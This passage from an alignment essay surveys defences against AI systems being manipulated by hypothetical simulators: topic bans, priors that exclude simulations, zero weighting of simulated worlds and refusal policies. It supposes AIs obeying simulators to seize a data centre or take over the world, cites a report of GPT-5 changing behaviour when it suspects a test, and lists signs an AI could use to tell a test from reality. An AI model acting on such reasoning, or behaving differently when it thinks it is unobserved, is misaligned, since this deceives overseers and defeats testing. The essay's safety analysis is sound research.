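But a capable AI would have its own reasons to raise the subject. For example, it might wonder why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations in such a large and old universe (the Fermi paradox). In comments on Arbital, Christiano doubted that anyone could enforce the ban, since a sophisticated AI can imagine any scenario that humans can. He was more optimistic about straightforward ways to prevent the harm, and thought the disagreement came from different expectations about how sophisticated AI would work.

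A related argument, from an unsigned reply to Yudkowsky's page, is that by the time an AI has enough computing power to simulate a hostile superintelligence, it will probably also be thinking about how to think. Its designers would then need it to judge its own robustness accurately, which they would have to achieve anyway. A defender of the page answered that the danger is greatest for an AI whose preferences keep it from using all its abilities, because it could contain a smaller, hostile mind without that restraint. This is a good reason to want a ban, but it doesn't answer Christiano's doubt about enforcing one.

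Yudkowsky hoped for safeguards that would raise an alarm when the AI began to imagine distant superintelligences planning to hack it. The commenter who argued with Kosoy about metacosmology suggested using the AI's motivation instead. The AI would learn to recognise when it was rebuilding its whole picture of the world from facts about its own existence and position (anthropic reasoning), and would find this unpleasant. If a task gave it a reason to continue anyway, it would stop and ask people what to do. The commenter thought this might be enough for an early superhuman AI that helps people build better ones, though perhaps not for a superintelligence. Kosoy could imagine training an AI this way but didn't consider it trivial.

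Stopping to ask seems more practical than a complete ban, but the AI still has to recognise the forbidden subject. Alice would want her AI to notice if a burglar sat at her keyboard and imitated her. This scenario closely resembles the simulation hypothesis, since in both cases somebody else controls the AI's inputs and wants its obedience. A ban broad enough to cover every version of the hypothesis could stop the AI from suspecting the burglar.

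### A prior without simulators

*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* suggests that people might use metacosmology, the study of civilisations in other universes, to engineer an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses. It warns that this might be very difficult in practice.

If the exclusion worked, no evidence could persuade the AI that it was being simulated, because evidence can't raise a prior probability of zero. Even if a simulator ran a trillion perfect copies of Alice's office, her AI would still attribute the keystrokes to a woman on Earth.

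To build such a prior, designers would have to know which hypotheses to remove. The hypotheses in the universal prior are programs, and the code of a short program doesn't show whether a civilisation will evolve when it runs. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so designers can't expect one that determines whether an arbitrary universe will ever contain simulators. Studying metacosmology, a subject Yudkowsky wants to keep away from the AI, might help them recognise the most likely cases. But Kosoy considers it potentially hazardous, because people who understood potential simulators would have to commit in advance to not giving in to blackmail.

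Kosoy also thinks the risk from a superintelligent AI depends on how much metacosmology it knows, so an AI that knows little about it may be safe for the time being without any special prior.

People sometimes reject theories in a similar way. A commenter on *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi's essay about the Oracle, had decided that any cosmology is almost certainly wrong if it implies that the commenter is a Boltzmann brain, a mind with false memories that forms by chance from randomly moving particles. The rule seems reasonable for a person, partly because nobody is trying to get around it. But simulators who knew how an atheist prior worked would have a reason to look for hypotheses it fails to exclude.

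A milder approach is to help the true hypothesis instead of excluding false ones. A participant in the discussion of *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggested letting hypotheses refer to the AI's own source code while adding very little to their description length. The instruction "find the machine that runs this code" would then be short. Suppose the true hypothesis needs 300 bits to locate the AI's data and a simulation hypothesis needs 250. If the new instruction lets both locate the data in 40 bits, the simulation hypothesis loses its 50-bit advantage.

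This approach is much easier to specify than an atheist prior because it doesn't require a definition of "simulation". But the replica runs the same code, so the instruction identifies the replica just as easily. The participant hoped only to make the true hypothesis about as probable as the harmful ones, and expected the AI to need another method for acting safely under the remaining uncertainty.

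### Counting only worlds that nobody simulates

With zero weighting, the AI can believe whatever the evidence supports, but its objective counts only what happens in unsimulated worlds. Suppose Alice's AI is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation. If it is right, obeying the simulator is worth +1 to it, and if it is wrong, obeying is worth −1. Refusing is worth 0 either way. The ordinary expected value of obeying is

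0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−1) = 0.998

so the AI obeys. With zero weighting, the expected value is

0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × (−1) = −0.001

and the AI refuses. The loss is tiny, but it is still worse than the 0 it gets for refusing.

Giving simulated worlds a small weight might not stop the AI from obeying the simulator. If the weight is w, the AI obeys whenever 0.999w is greater than 0.001, so w has to be below 1/999 to prevent this. The simulator can also offer a larger reward, and with a weight of one in a million, the AI would obey for any reward above about 1,001. No finite reward works if the weight is exactly zero.

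A commenter on Matolcsi's essay suggested a version of this design, an oracle whose goal is to give accurate answers to its makers in the base universe, the one that nobody simulates. The commenter argued that this oracle would escape the problem because it would be indifferent to how well it performed in simulations. With this goal, the Oracle in Matolcsi's story could still believe that it was probably in a simulation, but it would ignore the simulated presidents and predict that the real one would be happier after a war. The same commenter warned against building pure oracles at all, because their predictions could be self-fulfilling.

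Matolcsi himself weighs worlds by how much is at stake in them. He thinks he is probably in a simulation whenever he writes about simulations, and that a message might appear in the sky to thank him for his work before the simulators end the simulation. But he wouldn't bet $100 on seeing the message, because the money would be worthless to him if the simulation were about to end. In his earlier post about bargaining with a rogue AI, Matolcsi describes such reasoning as the reverse of Pascal's Wager, in which God almost certainly exists but people should act as if he didn't, because more depends on their choices if he doesn't.

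He didn't fully accept this argument. The simulators' universe might be so much larger than ours that even a tiny share of it would be worth more than everything people could reach here. An AI that weighed the stakes would then favour obeying the simulators unless it gave much less weight to simulated worlds. In the discussion of his later essay, Matolcsi said that an offer of resources in the outside world is a fair deal, not manipulation. It may be fair to an AI with its own goal, but it helps Alice only if the resources go to something she values and the AI really is in a simulation. If the AI is on Earth, its obedience harms her and she gets nothing in return.

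Zero weighting leads to the same choices as an atheist prior if both designs use the same definition of "simulated". The AI ranks its actions by their results in the remaining worlds, and the ranking is the same whether those worlds have a total probability of 0.1% or 100%. The practical difference is that an AI with zero weighting can still honestly tell Alice that it thinks it is in a simulation. Another commenter on Matolcsi's essay thought that a prior over worlds is partly a choice about what to care about, as in ethics, although logical and mathematical facts make some priors more natural. On that view, the two designs are even more similar.

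The calculation above takes the AI's objective as given, but Alice's AI has to learn its objective from her, which gives a simulator another way to influence it. For example, the AI might assign 99.9% probability to hypotheses in which a replica of Alice wants it to seize the data centre. If it averages over all its hypotheses to work out what "Alice" wants, it will conclude that she wants it to seize the data centre. If it then gives simulated worlds zero weight when choosing an action, it will focus on seizing the data centre in the real world. The AI therefore has to ignore simulated worlds both when it works out Alice's wishes and when it chooses an action.

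### Refusing whoever runs the simulation

An AI with a refusal policy never does what a simulator wants just to gain a reward or avoid a punishment. Kosoy recommends such a policy, at least against blackmail, to people who study metacosmology. The commenter on Wyeth's post who thought simulators would ignore an AI that refuses them was proposing the same policy for AIs.

The commenter sketched the idea in terms of the probabilities of two worlds, the real one and one in which a simulator reproduces all the AI's observations in order to influence it. If the AI's policy disregards the simulator, the simulator has no reason to reproduce the observations, so the second world's probability falls to zero.

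For example, if the simulators predict that the AI will refuse them, they won't copy Alice's log, so their program's output won't match it. An AI that knew it would refuse could therefore treat the log as evidence against this type of simulator. But the argument remains informal, and it doesn't help an AI that forms its beliefs before it chooses a policy.

The policy might also have to be extremely reliable. In the earlier example, a simulator uses one planet's resources to make enough copies for some chance of winning a galaxy with a hundred billion planets. If nothing else affects the decision, the attempt is worthwhile when the AI has more than a one-in-100-billion chance of obeying, and nobody could guarantee an AI's behaviour that precisely. In practice, a simulator with limited resources would probably prefer AIs that obey more often, so a much less reliable policy might be enough to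 protect Alice. The policy wouldn't deter simulators with other motives, such as curiosity about how civilisations develop, but they don't need the AI to obey them.

Refusal may matter most when the simulator makes threats rather than promises. Another participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post pointed out that if an AI obeys and the promised reward doesn't arrive, it has evidence that the simulator doesn't exist. But an AI that gives in to a threat never finds out whether the simulator would have carried it out, so the threat can remain credible for much longer.

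Ordinary training might produce a refusal policy without anyone planning it. A commenter on Matolcsi's essay compared the simulators' offer to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands five dollars and backs the demand with an absurdly large promise or threat. Users could exploit an AI that took such demands seriously, for instance to make it produce racial slurs. The commenter expected companies to train this weakness out of their products long before anyone built an AI more capable than humans.

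Such training would probably teach an AI to distrust threats from its users. It might be less effective against a threat that the AI inferred itself through a long argument about other civilisations.

An AI could also dismiss the idea that it might be in a simulation. Matolcsi guesses that an AI with this attitude wouldn't be capable of the complicated plotting needed to take over the world. But he admits that some people are very shrewd about politics and deception and would never take an argument about simulations seriously. If an AI could be like them, Alice might be able to build a capable AI that ignores simulators.

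### What counts as a simulation?

An atheist prior and zero weighting both depend on a definition of "simulated" that still works after the AI has revised its physics. If "simulated" means "produced by a computation" and the AI discovers that the laws of nature are best described as a computation, every world would count as simulated, and an AI with zero weighting would give no weight to any world. The definition "run on a computer in another universe" avoids this problem but excludes simulations run in a distant galaxy. "Run on purpose by an agent" avoids the problem and includes those simulations, but the AI then needs a definition of "agent" that applies to minds unlike any it has met.

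An AI could also look for signs that its world is real. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists several: the real world is large and detailed, it contains far more computing power than the AI needs, and its simple laws can explain how the AI came to exist. The AI could also make a brilliant trade on the stock market and watch the response, because operators would find it very hard to fake a billion human-level trades that each reacted to it.

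These tests should expose an environment that people have built on today's computers, but not a simulation of an entire universe, which would contain its own stock markets and history of how the AI came to exist. According to the website, a superintelligence might still wonder about simulators beyond physics, but there is no particular reason to think those simulators would care how it treats people.

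The same page connects the question to current models by citing the developer's report on GPT-5, in which the evaluator METR found that the model sometimes reasons about being in a test and changes its approach. An AI that disregarded simulations would have less reason to do this, if its definition of a simulation covered its developers' tests. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) also addresses models that behave well mainly under supervision, but it proposes the opposite remedy, engineering the AI's worldview so that it believes it is in a simulation. This could make Alice's AI more cautious, but also more receptive to a hostile simulator.

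Some hypotheses can cause the same problem without involving a simulation. Taylor's zoos, for example, are real planets. Matolcsi adds that the owners could surround such a planet with a shell of fake stars to hide what they do in the rest of the universe. Everything the inhabitants see except the stars would be real. An atheist prior wouldn't exclude this planet, and an AI with zero weighting would count it in full.

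Designers could widen the definition to include any world that somebody arranged to influence the AI. That would cover the zoo, but also the burglar at Alice's keyboard, whom the AI needs to take seriously. It might even cover the real office, since Alice's colleagues arranged it to influence the AI.

A refusal policy handles zoos better because it depends on what someone wants from the AI, not on whether the AI's world is simulated or physical. The AI can refuse the zoo's owner for the same reason it refuses a simulator. But Alice, the AI's principal, also controls much of its situation and wants it to obey her, so the AI still needs a way to distinguish her from everyone else who wants its obedience.

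### When the AI really is a copy

If a simulator has built a million replicas of Alice's office, nearly all the AIs that receive her keystrokes are copies. Yudkowsky wanted a defence that would work even then, and all four designs could provide it. With these designs, each copy acts as it would on Earth, so the simulator gains no influence over the original by making more copies.

The topic ban and the atheist prior work by leaving the copies with a false picture of their situation. If a simulator wrote a message in the sky and offered ten planets, a copy with an atheist prior would have to blame a broken camera or a prank by Alice's colleagues. No later evidence could lead it to the right explanation. This is mainly a problem for the copy, but the original would be equally unable to recognize the truth if people on Earth turned out to live in a simulation.

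A copy with zero weighting could recognise that it was in a simulation, but it would have no reason to care about anyone around it. Matolcsi argues that the joy and suffering of people in a simulation of the whole Earth would still be real. While the copy thinks it might be on Earth, it will keep serving the replica of Alice, because it acts as if that were true. The risk grows once the evidence for a simulation is overwhelming. The copy would then base its actions on whatever strange explanations remained that didn't involve a simulation, and if it became completely certain that it was simulated, all its actions would have zero value.

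Giving the people in simulations some weight would protect them, but it would also let a simulator threaten them to influence the AI.

An AI that refuses every simulator would also turn down offers that might help people. If Alice's colleagues got the AI's goal wrong and it took over the world, Matolcsi's promise of ten planets for sparing humanity would have no effect on it. An AI that refuses threats but accepts fair trades could accept this offer, but its designers would face Nesov's problem of telling blackmail from ordinary bargaining.
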